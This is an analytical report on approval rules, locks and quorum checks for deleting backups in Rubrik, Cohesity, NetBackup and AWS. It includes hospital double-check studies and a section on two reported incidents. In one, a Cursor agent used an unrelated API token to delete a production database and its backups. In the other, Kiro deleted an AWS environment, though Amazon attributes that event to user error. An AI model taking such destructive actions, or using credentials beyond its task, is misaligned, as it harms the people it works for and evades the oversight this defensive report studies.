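Cohesity's hardening guide gives no rule for refusals in quorum groups. The process in Cohesity's patent counts approvals until time runs out and has no step at which a refusal stops the request. If the product works the same way, three people out of five could refuse a deletion and the other two could still approve it.

The table gives the chance that a harmful request passes when each of five independent approvers answers and approves it with probability 0.3.

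| Product and setting | What one refusal does | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrik, one approval (default) | Ends the request | 0.30 |
| Rubrik, two approvals | Ends the request | 0.09 |
| Oracle, two approvals | Ends the request | 0.09 |
| Cohesity quorum group, two approvals | Nothing, if the product follows the patent | 0.47 |
| Cohesity quorum group, three approvals | Nothing, if the product follows the patent | 0.16 |

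Rubrik's figures hold only if approvers who doubt a request press "deny". Many people who are unsure will instead leave it for a colleague who knows the system better. Their doubt then doesn't count as a denial, and a request that needs one approval passes with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.83. A company using Rubrik should therefore tell its approvers to deny any request they don't understand, since the requester can submit it again with a better explanation.

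A single refusal will sometimes block a legitimate request. If all five approvers had to agree and each wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, 23% of those requests would fail. Blocking some legitimate deletions is usually acceptable because deletions are rarely urgent.

### Approving through a ticket system

Service accounts can't sign in to Rubrik's web interface, according to Rubrik's *Authentication*, but they can approve requests through Rubrik's API. Fortanix, which sells software for managing encryption keys, also lets companies name an application as an approver.

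In the main use that Rubrik describes, a person still makes the decision. Many companies handle approvals in ServiceNow, a system for IT tickets, and their managers would rather not learn another program. In Rubrik's suggested setup, ServiceNow regularly checks Rubrik for pending requests and creates an approval record for each. A person clicks "Approve" or "Deny" in ServiceNow, which then sends the decision to Rubrik through a service account.

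Rubrik's own record of that approval contains the service account's ID. It includes the person's name only if the integration writes it in the optional comment field, where Rubrik recommends putting both the name and the ticket number. Anyone who has stolen the service account's secret could approve a request and cite a nonexistent ticket in the comment, so an auditor has to compare each approval with the record in ServiceNow.

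The integration also moves part of the control from Rubrik to ServiceNow. Anyone who can edit the ServiceNow workflow can, in effect, approve deletions. If ServiceNow assigns a deletion ticket to the administrator who requested the deletion, Rubrik receives the request from one account and the approval from another, so it has no obvious way to detect that one person did both. ServiceNow therefore has to prevent people from approving their own requests.

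ServiceNow's *Multiple approvers* (2025) describes a setting that requires everyone to approve and ends the request immediately if anyone rejects it. A company could have five people decide this way in ServiceNow and pass a single approval to Rubrik. The 0.002 calculated above would then apply, although Rubrik would log only one approver.

Approvers may see less in ServiceNow than they would in Rubrik. The suggested record contains the requester's name, the type of operation and the request ID. According to *Quorum-Based Authorization Techniques*, approvers who open a request in the backup system can also see which objects it affects and what would change. Someone who reads only that "J. Smith" wants to modify an SLA domain can't tell whether retention is going from 30 days to 60 or from three years to one day. A company that uses the integration should copy the old and new settings into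 the ticket.

### Accounts that need no approval

Rubrik also lets a company exempt named service accounts from an approval policy. *Quorum-Based Authorization Techniques* explains that this lets customers automate protected operations. Without an exemption, a script that deletes the backups of retired test machines every night would leave a request waiting every morning, the same problem that NetApp's customers had with expired snapshots.

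Anyone who has an exempt account's secret can do what would otherwise take both a requester and an approver. The exemption applies only to the policy that names the account, which limits the damage if the company has written narrow policies. But if one policy covers every database, the script for test machines can delete the payroll backups too. An AI agent running under that account could do the same by mistake, and no one would receive an approval request. The person who approves the exemption is in effect approving every later deletion by that account under that policy.

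NetBackup also allows exemptions, although Cohesity recommends against them. Since version 11.0, administrators can limit an exemption to particular operations and a set period, according to Cohesity's *Configure multiperson authorization*. For example, an account could be exempt for two hours on a Sunday night and need approval for the rest of the week. Adding an exempt user requires approval.

Some deletions in NetBackup skip approval even when no exemption applies. Certain database programs keep their own catalog of backups, and when they synchronize it with NetBackup's, they can send NetBackup requests to expire backups. These requests create no approval ticket, so a database administrator might be able to remove backups from the database side unless the company blocks direct expiration. Cohesity explains how to block it for Oracle databases.

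Cohesity recommends that automation accounts in its main product be able to run backups and restores but not manage object deletion or DataLock, its form of immutability. A company that follows this advice has to rely on scheduled retention for deletion, which is safer than giving a script the right to delete.

### When the requester and the approver are both programs

Rubrik's documentation does not require a person to be involved when a service account approves a request. Suppose an AI agent managing storage asks to delete old backups, and a script using a second service account approves every request that has a ticket number. This satisfies Rubrik's quorum, but it is not multi-person authorization, because no person has agreed to the deletion.

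An intruder who steals only the agent's credentials still can't approve its requests directly, and the log records both steps. The second program may even be a better check than a tired colleague if it tests something definite. It could look up each machine in the company's inventory and approve only if the machine has been out of service for 90 days. It would apply that test as strictly to the thousandth request as to the first. Rubrik's API accepts a list of requests to deny but only one to approve at a time, which does little to slow a script that can repeat the call.

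Such a test covers only what its author thought of. If the inventory wrongly lists the payroll server as retired, the agent and the script will make the same mistake because both use that inventory. If one engineer wrote both programs and keeps both secrets on one server, that engineer or a single intruder can control the whole process. Replacing the script with a second AI model would allow more flexible judgments, but a model that reads only the agent's explanation cannot independently detect the inventory error.

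A company that wants to automate both requesting and approving should put different people in charge of the two programs and have the approving program check facts that the requester can't change. It should also send unusual requests, such as a first deletion from a production system, to a person, and make the important backups immutable. In Cohesity's product, nobody can shorten the lock on a backup that DataLock already covers. Cohesity also lets the system clock gain at most 10 minutes every 14 days, so an attacker who set it forward to make locks expire could end a 30-day lock only about 20 minutes early.

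## AWS Backup: approval for recovery, a time lock against deletion

Cohesity's customers can combine an approval rule with a lock, so that a mistaken approval doesn't destroy the backup. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, relies on a lock alone to prevent deletion and uses approval for recovery. In June 2025, it launched multi-party approval for its backup service, AWS Backup, which lets customers reach their backups after they have lost the AWS account that owns them (AWS, 2025). An AWS account is a container for a customer's resources, much like an Azure subscription.

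An intruder with root access, which gives full rights over an account, can't delete locked backups but can still shut the company out of the account, leaving it unable to reach them. Before the launch, AWS says, the company then had to go through AWS Support to get back in.

### How the lock works

AWS's lock, Vault Lock, has two modes for a standard vault. In governance mode, anyone with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can remove it after a cooling-off period called the grace time. AWS says that even the root user and AWS itself cannot remove it after that.

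The customer chooses a grace time of 3 to 36,500 days, during which an administrator can still change or remove the lock. The upper limit is about 100 years, so a vault can be in compliance mode without ever becoming immutable in practice. AWS reports `"Locked": true` even during the grace time, so an auditor also has to check the lock date.

Each recovery point in a locked vault keeps the retention period it had when AWS created it. If an administrator cuts a backup plan's retention from 365 days to 7, only new backups get the shorter period. If Potthast's October copies had been in such a vault, they would have survived his edit.

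A cut in retention does harm more slowly. If nobody noticed for 100 days, the company would have 265 of its old daily backups and the latest 7, with a 93-day gap. Setting a minimum retention period on the lock prevents this, because any backup job with a shorter retention period then fails. The company gets no new backups until somebody corrects the plan, but people are more likely to notice failing jobs than a slowly widening gap.

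Multi-party approval works only with what AWS calls a logically air-gapped vault. AWS stores the vault's contents in its own accounts, always applies compliance mode and requires a retention period of at least 7 days. In the sample output in AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, the lock date is the same as the creation date, which suggests that there is no grace period. A company should therefore test its settings with seven-day backups first.

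Locked backups can still be lost if someone closes the account, because AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes the vault's contents despite the lock. The approval team can still retrieve the data during the suspension, which is much longer than Azure's default 14 days of soft delete. Encryption keys are another weak point, as in Azure. AWS recommends using its own keys, and advises customers who must manage theirs to keep them in an account in a separate recovery organization.

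AWS doesn't require multi-party approval for deleting backups. In May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed four protected operations for AWS Backup: opening access to a vault from another account, revoking that access, assigning an approval team and detaching one. The only other operations on the list concern payment encryption keys. In a standard vault without a lock, one administrator with the right permissions can delete backups. If the vault is locked in governance mode, the administrator has to remove the lock first, but still doesn't need a second person's approval.

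### Recovering from a lost account

Suppose a retailer keeps the backups of its order database in a logically air-gapped vault. The retailer's AWS accounts form an "organization", AWS's term for a group of accounts managed together. The retailer sets up a second organization just for recovery, with a separate sign-in system, which AWS advises buying from a different vendor. An intruder who controls the retailer's main directory then can't sign in as an approver.

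In the second organization, an administrator invites five people to an approval team and sets the threshold at three. According to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, a team must have 3 to 20 members and require at least two approvals. The team becomes active only when everyone has accepted the invitation. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault and a clean recovery account, and the vault's administrator assigns the team to the vault. The retailer should do this in advance, because it can share the team during an attack only if it can still access the account that owns the team.

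When an intruder takes over the vault's account, the recovery goes as follows:

1. **Request.** An employee signs in to the recovery account, enters the vault's identifier and explains the emergency in a comment. The retailer needs a copy of that identifier outside the lost account.
2. **Session.** AWS opens an approval session, which lasts up to 24 hours, and emails the five approvers. They can see who is asking, from which account, for which operation and why.
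3. **Vote.** Each approver accepts or rejects the request, and AWS counts silence as a rejection. On the third approval, AWS carries out the operation automatically, provided the requester still has permission for it.
4. **Access.** AWS creates a "restore access backup vault" in the recovery account. It shows what is in the original vault but holds no data of its own.
5. **Restore.** The employee picks a recovery point and restores the database. If someone deletes the access vault, the backups stay where they are.

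The newest backup may contain the intruder's changes. AWS therefore recommends restoring into an isolated environment and starting with the latest backup from before the break-in. If that backup fails the checks, the company tries the next older one.

As in Azure, the approvers grant access rather than permission for one action, so the employee can restore anything in the vault, not only the order database. But a wrong approval here exposes data instead of destroying it, and an intruder would need control of an account with which the retailer had shared the approval team to exploit it. AWS still tells approvers to confirm each request through another channel.

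AWS's further claim that no single person can access the backup data alone is true only of access through the team. An administrator of the account that owns the vault can restore from it, or share it with an outside account, without asking the team. An intruder who copies data before extorting money, as Storm-0501 did, could do the same.

If nobody answers a recovery request, the company stays offline, whereas in the other products an unanswered deletion request leaves the backup in place. If each approver again has an 80% chance of answering in time and approves every genuine request, a request that needs three of five approvals succeeds 94% of the time, so about one recovery in 17 would need a second request.

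AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced a way to find unresponsive approvers before an emergency. An administrator starts a test session and sees who answers. AWS recommends doing this every 90 days. The test shows only whether approvers respond. To check whether they also read the requests, a company could occasionally send one that they should reject.

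### Why the team must agree to its own removal

If an intruder with root access could detach the team from the vault, the backups would still be there, but the company would again depend on AWS Support to reach them. The intruder could then close the account. Unless the company regained control within 90 days, AWS would delete the backups even though the lock was still in place.

For this reason, detaching the team needs the team's own approval. According to AWS, this rule means that even someone with root access can't prevent a recovery through the team. AWS applies the same rule to replacing the team, changing its members or threshold, deleting it, and revoking access it has granted. But if too many members have left, the team can't approve the changes needed to fix it, a lockout much like Stibor's in Veeam.

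Assigning the first team to a vault needs no approval. An intruder who finds a vault without a team could apparently assign one of their own, and the company would then need the intruder's consent to remove it. Companies should therefore assign a team as soon as they create a vault. AWS also describes an optional organization-wide policy that blocks all teams except those listed in it.

### One-time codes for approvers

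Approvers vote through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service, whose administrators can reset passwords. One administrator could therefore have reset three approvers' passwords and cast three votes. To prevent this, AWS introduced a one-time code for multi-party approval in February (AWS, 2026) and announced the same requirement for AWS Backup in May (AWS, 2026). When approvers vote, they receive a six-digit code at their registered email address and have ten minutes and three attempts to enter it.

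The code confirms only that the voter can read a particular mailbox. If the dishonest administrator also runs the company's email, or can change the registered address, the code adds little protection. It also doesn't test the voter's judgment, since someone who approves requests without reading them can still copy six digits.

The code can also hinder a genuine recovery. An attack that shuts down the company's accounts may also take down its email, and approvers can't vote without the code. AWS suggests sending the portal link through other channels when emails are slow, but the code itself comes by email. Approvers therefore need registered addresses with a provider that doesn't depend on the systems they may have to recover.

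### A lock without exceptions, or approval with exceptions

The time lock has no keyholders to persuade, or to threaten as criminals did in the Northern Bank robbery. It blocks deletion by a careless administrator, an intruder with root access or an AI agent with a convincing explanation. It also works whether or not anyone understands the clean-up rule.

But the lock also blocks legitimate requests to delete backups or shorten their retention. If a backup's retention is set to "Always" when the grace time ends, AWS keeps the backup forever and continues to charge for it. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, the only way to delete it is to close the account, which also deletes every other backup in the account. Customers can guard against this by setting a maximum retention on the lock. With a maximum of 400 days, a job with a mistyped retention of 3,650 days fails before it stores anything.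 AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes how a company can also limit the retention periods that locks may set anywhere in its organization.

Privacy law is a harder problem, because European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". A company can't erase a former customer's record from a locked vault until the backup expires, which could take as long as the company's retention period, whether that is 35 days or seven years. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, hasn't settled whether such a wait is lawful. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which draws on answers from 764 organizations, lists deletion from backups as one of seven recurring problems and says that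 regulators may issue guidance on what "undue delay" means for backups.

Requiring approval wouldn't solve this well either. A recovery point usually holds a whole database, so two administrators who agreed to delete it to erase one person's data would destroy everybody else's as well. It would probably be better to keep locked backups of personal data for a short time, and to delete erased people's data again after any restore. Some companies have the opposite duty, to preserve records. Cohasset Associates, a consultancy, has assessed Vault Lock for use under US financial regulations. AWS gives seven years as an example of how long banks may have to keep records, and letting two colleagues grant an exception for those records is itself a risk.

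The third complaint about locks is cost. A lock adds to the storage bill only for backups that the company would otherwise have deleted early. Approval has an expected cost too. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone submits a harmful deletion request, a 30% chance that the approvers let it through, and a loss of $5 million if they do. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $30,000 a year. If the lock adds less than that to the annual storage bill, it is cheaper. The case for the lock is strongest for recent backups, which a company rarely wants to delete early and is likely to need after an attack.

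For that reason, many companies would do best to lock backups for the first few months and require approval for deletions after that. By Mandiant's figures, a 30-day lock would cover most attacks, but espionage goes undiscovered for a median of 122 days, so covering it would take a much longer lock. Veeam's customers can already combine a lock with approval in this way for manual deletions.

This is awkward to arrange in AWS, where the lock lasts for a backup's entire retention. A company could keep 180-day copies in a logically air-gapped vault and seven-year copies in a standard vault without a lock. It would then pay for two sets of backups, which customers have been able to avoid since November 2025 by backing up directly to the logically air-gapped vault (AWS, 2025). AWS also requires no second approval for deletions from the standard vault, so the company would have to limit the right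 to delete there to very few people and exclude AI agents.

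## Two deletions by AI agents that no second person approved

In December 2025 one of AWS's own services went down. According to the Financial Times, an AI coding agent had deleted the environment the service ran in. Four months later another agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. Neither agent needed a second person's approval for the deletion.

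### The Kiro disruption at AWS

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can change running systems as well as write code. On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions as the operator. It said the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

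Amazon published a correction the next day. It attributes the disruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not to AI. The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and a spokesperson told The Stack this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and says it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. GeekWire points out that the Financial Times had included the user-error defense in its original story.

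The newspaper reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December event are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon's correction doesn't dispute that the engineer could make the change alone. A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why an agent would choose it. That choice hardly matters for an approval rule, though. Amazon has a point, because an engineer who typed the same commands under the same role wouldn't have needed approval either.

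### Who normally had to approve

Accounts differ on what approval was normally required. The Decoder reports that the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval before making changes. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve the changes it proposes. These may be the same rule, if the engineer running Kiro counts as one of the two people.

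Amazon told reporters that, by default, Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" and that users configure which actions it can take. That request presumably goes to the developer who gave Kiro the task, which makes it a weaker safeguard than approval by a second person. Amazon hasn't said whether the prompt was on in December. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the prompt was off or that somebody had approved a whole series of actions at once.

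Whichever version is right, inherited permissions explain how Kiro could avoid the approval. An agent that runs under its operator's role can do whatever the operator can do. If the role lets the operator skip an approval step, the agent skips it too, and the system never creates a request for an approver to refuse. The change doesn't look like a violation because the role allows it.

A company may tolerate such a role for years because the few engineers who hold it know when to ask a colleague, even though they don't have to. An AI agent given the same permissions doesn't acquire that habit from them.

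### The peer review AWS introduced

After the incident, AWS introduced several safeguards, including staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the review covers an agent's access. The wording suggests that a colleague reviews the access, not each change made with it. If so, the review has the same weakness as a temporary role in Azure, since an engineer could get access for a small repair and an agent could then use that access to delete the environment.

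Under a stricter rule, the service that deletes environments would hold every request to delete a customer-facing environment until a colleague approved it, whatever the requester's role. This rule would have delayed Kiro's deletion. The colleague might have asked how long rebuilding would take and whether customers could do without the affected service in the meantime. They might also have approved the deletion, since deleting and recreating an environment is an ordinary way to repair one.

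An approval rule for deleting backups wouldn't have helped, because the harm was downtime. None of the accounts mentions lost data.

The Kiro case is easy to confuse with a later dispute about outages on Amazon's retail site, which Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also denied having introduced new approval requirements for engineers. That denial concerned the retail outages, not the peer review at AWS. The retail incident is closer to persuasion than the Kiro case is, because the engineer acted on an agent's advice. But the engineer was doing their own work, not reviewing a request.

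### PocketOS: one request deletes a database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with the hosting company Railway, on a unit of storage that Railway calls a volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system, it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`,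 with the volume's identifier. Railway's API immediately deleted the volume and its backups. The volume held the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a statement is generated to fit the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion request is better established because Railway also published it.

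In a post on Saturday, 25 April 2026, Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday, 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts it on Saturday, probably mistaking the date of the post for the date of the deletion.

The "30 hours" in many accounts is how much time had passed when Crane wrote, not the length of the outage. By then PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, without any newer data. Crane doesn't say how long the software was down. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and he spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

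Railway restored the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that this took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but the recent data was missing for about two days, and nearly all of that delay came before the recovery began. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday, 27 April, but time zones could explain the difference.

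Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure, whether or not a customer sets up its own backups. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable", so it is unclear whether Railway had erased them or only hidden them. Either way, Crane couldn't restore them himself.

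### An earlier deletion through the same request

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban reported on Railway's support forum that two volumes were in conflict and that an attempt to remove one through `volumeDelete` had deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's web interface. The thread records no recovery, and Railway's software later marked it as solved because nobody had replied further.

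This supports the kind of argument Amazon made about Kiro. Anyone with a valid token who had the wrong volume in mind could have made the same dangerous request without AI. Customers also could not rely much on the disaster backups, which the employee didn't mention even when asked whether an infrastructure-level copy would do. The company's documentation described the same deletion as permanent, but PocketOS got its data back from the company after a post that millions of people saw.

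### What Railway changed, and what it left alone

In August 2025, Railway added a 48-hour grace period for volumes deleted through its dashboard. After the PocketOS deletion, it extended the grace period to the API, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May, and also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so this change alone would have let him undo it.

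A grace period is soft delete and does not require a second person to approve the deletion. Forty-eight hours is also short compared with Azure's default of 14 days. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on the Friday before a long weekend, the period could end before anyone returned to work.

Railway's *Guardrails* lists three policies that a customer's administrators can switch on. Two restrict how members expose services to the internet, and the third restricts where new code may come from. None of them covers deleting volumes or backups, or requires a second person's approval.

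The tokens are also still broad. Crane complained that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the creation process hadn't made the choice obvious, and he promised to look at it again. Railway's *Public API* describes an account token as able to perform any action its owner may perform. A project token is limited to one environment, so a staging token couldn't have reached PocketOS's production volume. But the token's actions within that environment aren't restricted, so a production token created to manage domains could apparently have deleted the production volume too.

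Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends regularly exporting the database to separate storage, and says these exports are the only copies that survive the deletion of a volume or project. However, its worked example puts that storage in the same Railway project. An agent with an account token could presumably delete it too, so the exports are safer with a different provider, under credentials that no agent can find.

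### Where an approval rule would have had to apply

PocketOS had rules for its agent. After the deletion, the agent quoted one that forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a request to Railway. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the services that carry out destructive operations have to enforce the limits. The table applies his point to the places where an approval rule might have gone.

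| Where the rule applies | Would it have held the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | No. The agent could ignore them |
| Railway's dashboard | No. The agent used the API |
| Requests to delete a backup | No. The agent deleted the volume, and the backups went with it |
| Requests to delete a volume, with approval possible by token | Not reliably. The agent could have approved its own request |
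| Requests to delete a volume, with approval only by a person who has signed in | Yes, until that person answered |

The third row matters most for companies that buy backup products. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists separate requests for deleting a backup and deleting a volume. A rule modeled on the standard list of protected backup operations would have covered only the request to delete a backup. Azure's guard doesn't need to cover deleting the source, because the backups in the vault survive it. At Railway, deleting the volume also deleted its backups. A company can check whether its own backups would survive by deleting a test server and trying to restore it.

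The fourth row also concerns inherited permissions. An account token carries its owner's permissions, so if owners could approve deletions through the API, an agent holding the token could approve them too. Veeam prevents this by blocking both deletions and approvals through its APIs.

The last row also leaves a problem for a small company. Railway attributed the agent's request to the account of whoever created the token. People usually may not approve their own requests, so Crane could not have answered it, and PocketOS would have needed a colleague available at any hour to do so. Giving the agent its own identity would solve this, because Crane would no longer count as the requester and could approve or refuse the request. The agent would also not need to use his permissions.

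Crane asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't stop an agent that already has the volume's identifier. Approval by text message would, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

Other cloud services already enforce approval in this way. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) describes a feature of the company's data platform that prevents any administrator from carrying out a protected operation alone, once a customer has attached a policy to the account. Protected operations include changes to data retention settings and to the approval rules themselves. Snowflake checks the operation when someone tries to execute it, so an agent with an administrator's permissions should have to wait for approval, as the administrator would.

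### What an approver would have seen

Neither Kiro nor Cursor had to persuade an approver, so the cases don't show that an agent's explanation can win approval or that an approver would have refused the deletions.

At PocketOS, the agent might have written in an approval request that it wanted to remove a staging volume to fix a credential mismatch. That would have sounded like routine maintenance, and if the agent's later account is accurate, the agent would have believed it. Crane could have looked for signs of dishonesty in the explanation and found none. To catch the error, he would have needed to learn from another source that the volume belonged to production. Railway's API can return a volume's environment and list its backups, so the request could have shown both next to the agent's explanation.

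## Medication checks in hospitals: how much a second checker catches

Children's hospitals have used a two-person rule for medication for decades. One nurse prepares a dose and a second checks it for mistakes before the patient receives it, much as an approver checks a deletion before the software carries it out. Researchers have watched these checks and counted the errors the second nurse missed.

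Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who didn't know how they had checked it then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required a second nurse's check for 3,563 of the doses:

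| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer alone. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second at least part of the answer.

The nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they didn't. Errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and most could have done only minor harm. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or none.

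### When the first person supplies the answer

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a painkiller per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The right dose is 180 milligrams, or 7.5 milliliters of a syrup that contains 24 milligrams per milliliter. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and draws up 13 milliliters. A second nurse who calculates the dose from the chart gets 7.5 milliliters and sees that the syringe holds too much. If the first nurse instead says, "She's 21 kilos, so that's 13 milliliters," the second may check only the multiplication and agree.

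An approver who reads the requester's reason before looking at the facts makes a primed check. If Potthast had told a colleague about the 36 months of monthly backups, the colleague would probably have checked only that the new setting said 36 months. To check independently, the colleague would have had to work out which recovery points would survive the edit before reading the reason. Backup software could encourage this by showing the old and new settings first and hiding the reason until the approver has entered how many recovery points the change will delete. In ISE-T, a research system, the whole check is independent because a second administrator makes the same change separately.

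The Sydney study can't show how much better an independent check would be, because nurses checked only one dose in a hundred independently, even though the policy explained step by step how to do it. A company that only tells its approvers to think for themselves should expect similarly few independent checks.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it. Among the 1,577, the odds of an error were 29% lower for double-checked doses (confidence interval 5% to 46% lower). Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, so many of them may have asked because they were unsure. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, which would explain part of the difference. Voluntary checks depend on people noticing when they are unsure, and Potthast doesn't seem to have been unsure.

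### What other hospital studies found

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One, from Finland, linked double-checking to fewer errors. Another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. The reviewers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Westbrook worked on both this review and the Sydney study, so the two aren't entirely independent.

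In the study that found no significant difference, Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Only 33% of the pairs told to double-check caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. All of the double-checking pairs caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. Some second nurses wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern. The sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

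A wrong drug is presumably easier to spot than a wrong dose, because the drug's name is on the label and the dose has to be worked out. Backup approvers probably face the same difference. They may easily notice that a request names the wrong server, but miss that changing "daily" to "monthly" will delete 324 recovery points.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organization, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but still supported judicious use of independent checks. Both positions are reasonable, because the research hasn't shown that independent checks fail but gives little support for requiring a second signature on every routine dose.

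Newer work mostly explains why the checks are weak. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip checks when they are interrupted, overworked, unable to find a colleague or confident that the risk is low. Junior nurses are sometimes reluctant to challenge senior ones. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked dose calculations, the step where a second person has to do some independent work, only 30% of the time.

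People also skip checks in simulations designed to test them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise for nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, the median participant performed one of seven double-check items. The most common was the dosage check, which 48% performed.

Some hospitals have automated part of the checking. Zhao and colleagues report that, according to Dutch nurses, barcode systems handled five of the seven steps by comparing the scanned drug and patient with the electronic record. Backup software could likewise compare the old retention period with the new one and count the recovery points at risk. The approver would then have more time to consider whether the company still needs them.

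### How likely a checker is to repeat a mistake

If two people each miss an error 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases. The quorum calculations for Rubrik and Cohesity also assumed independence. That assumption fails when the second person sees the first person's answer, shares their misunderstanding or simply trusts them.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a standard way to allow for this, from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The handbook gives five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the checker errs after a colleague has erred. In the formulas, N is the probability that a checker working alone would err. The last column assumes that the first person also errs 1% of the time.

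| Dependence | Chance that the checker errs too | For N = 0.01 | How often both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.51 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

In the formulas, the checker repeats the colleague's error in some fraction *a* of cases and works as if alone in the rest, so the checker's probability of error is *a* + (1 − *a*)N. Setting *a* to 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 gives the low, moderate and high levels.

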